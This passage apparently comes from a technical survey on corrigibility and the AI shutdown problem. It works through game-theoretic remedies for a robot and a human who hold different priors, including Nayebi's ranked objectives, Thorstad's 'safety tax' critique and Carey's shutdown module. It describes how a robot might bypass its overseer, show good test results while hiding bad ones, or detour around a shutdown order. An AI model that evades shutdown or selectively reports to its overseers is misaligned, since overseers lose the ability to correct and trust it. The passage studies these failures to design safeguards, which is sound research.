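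The next table shows the remedies applied to the three disagreements from the two-prior map. Each cell gives the expected payoff first under R's prior, then under H's.

| Priors | No remedy | R adopts H's prior | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ = 0.9, $h$ = 0.5 | 0.80, 0 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| $r$ = 0.7, $h$ = 0.1 | 0.40, −0.80 | 0, 0 | 0.50, −0.10 |
| $r$ = 0.1, $h$ = 0.9 | 0, 0 | −0.80, 0.80 | −0.10, 0.70 |

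In the middle row, the average leaves both players better off than no remedy. But H has to keep a promise she would rather break, because after a good reading she must allow the action even though she gives the good state a probability of only 0.31. If R expects her to break the promise, it will go back to acting immediately instead of deferring. In the bottom row, R already gets 0 by switching itself off, which is the most it can expect under its prior, so it would never accept a compromise voluntarily and its designers would have to impose one.

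The players must average their priors once, before any evidence arrives, and then update the result. Suppose R's prior is 0.95 and H's is 0.5, so the average is 0.725. After a bad reading, the averaged prior falls to 0.145/(0.145 + 0.22), or about 0.40, and they should stop the action. If they updated separately and then averaged, they would get (0.83 + 0.20)/2, or about 0.51, and let the action go ahead. Under the averaged prior, updating first has an expected payoff of 0.45, compared with 0.525 for averaging first.

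The two methods differ because updating an averaged prior also changes the weights. R gave a bad reading a probability of 0.23 and H gave it 0.5, so a bad reading lowers R's weight from 0.5 to 0.23/0.73, or about 0.32. Andrew Critch proved a more general version in 2017, for a machine that serves two principals with different beliefs and goals. Any policy that can't be improved for one principal without hurting the other must shift its priorities towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted the machine's observations. Both principals may welcome this in advance, since each expects the evidence to favour their own beliefs. A human supervisor may like it less, because a run of evidence that R predicted better would reduce her say.

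### Making deference a separate objective

All of these remedies leave R's waiting dependent on somebody's probabilities. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes that dependence by giving R five objectives, in order of weight: to defer, to keep the off switch usable, to be truthful, to avoid irreversible effects, and to do its task. The deference objective gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. If task payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$, R always waits as long as its weights satisfy

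$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,$$

along with similar conditions on the lower weights. Any move other than waiting loses $2\alpha_1$, while R could gain at most $2\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ on caution and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task. With $B = 1$ and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, it would lose 20 to gain at most 19. An R at 0.9 that wants to bypass an H at 0.5 has only 0.10 to gain.

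This argument does not depend on either player's prior, so R waits whatever the players believe. Nayebi notes that the result also holds for any pattern of information and for a human who makes mistakes. If R has to learn the objectives, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to its errors in learning and planning, and wider gaps between the weights lower this bound.

Whether H benefits is a separate question, and Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. Guaranteeing a benefit requires two further assumptions: H must stop the action whenever its expected payoff, given what she knows, is below that of stopping, and shutting down must not be harmful on average. Nayebi's game has only one prior, so "expected payoff" is unambiguous. With two priors, H may satisfy the first assumption under her own prior and still lose. If her prior that the state is good is 0.9,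 she allows the action after either reading of the 80% signal. If only 30% of states are good, she loses an average of 0.40 per decision, whereas following the signal would have gained her 0.10. The guarantee is weaker still over several rounds, where it has content only if the worst expected task payoff along safe play is at least $B$, the most that a single round can pay.

Constant waiting also lowers the payoff. In the File Deletion Game with an even prior, an R that always waits silently earns 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi's robot can send messages, and if it told H the type of code, she would run exactly the code that works and the payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But the truthfulness objective only penalises false statements, so a silent robot fully satisfies it. A robot that shows H its good test results and hides the bad ones would satisfy both the truthfulness and deference objectives.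 Clark warns of a similar outcome, "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable in force".

Deferring reduces the payoff more when asking carries a penalty. In Tong's warehouse, a robot that asked before every grasp without explaining why would lose 100 each time, and the operator would always say yes.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls such losses a "safety tax". He criticizes a different remedy, training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In his example, an agent can press a button to extend a game and collect more coins, but the trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one. Its loss has no upper limit, because the extra coins can be worth any amount. Thorstad also doubts the usual arguments that a dangerous agent would be difficult to shut down, because a human request to shut down is evidence that something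 is wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences would take it into account.

That reply is weaker when priors differ. If H's prior is 0.5 and she refuses, an R with a prior of 0.9 can infer that her signal was bad and still prefer to act. One reason to accept some loss of payoff is that, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff function may leave out part of what H cares about. If it does, the strategy that scores highest on it isn't necessarily the best for her.

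Carey proposes a small shutdown module, which is more modest than a full ranking of objectives. It is simple enough to verify and works even if R's prior and goals are wrong. In the game with the sign error, hard-coded obedience to shutdown orders raises the average payoff to 0.9. H tells R to play safe, which a sound robot does for a payoff of 1, and she shuts down a faulty one before it does any damage. But if R can take a detour around the place where the order would reach it, the faulty robot does so and the large losses return. Designers could compensate R for being shut down by giving it the payoff it would otherwise have expected. In Carey's examples, this works if the detour slightly lowers R's payoff, but fails if the detour slightly raises it. Carey therefore wants R to have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.
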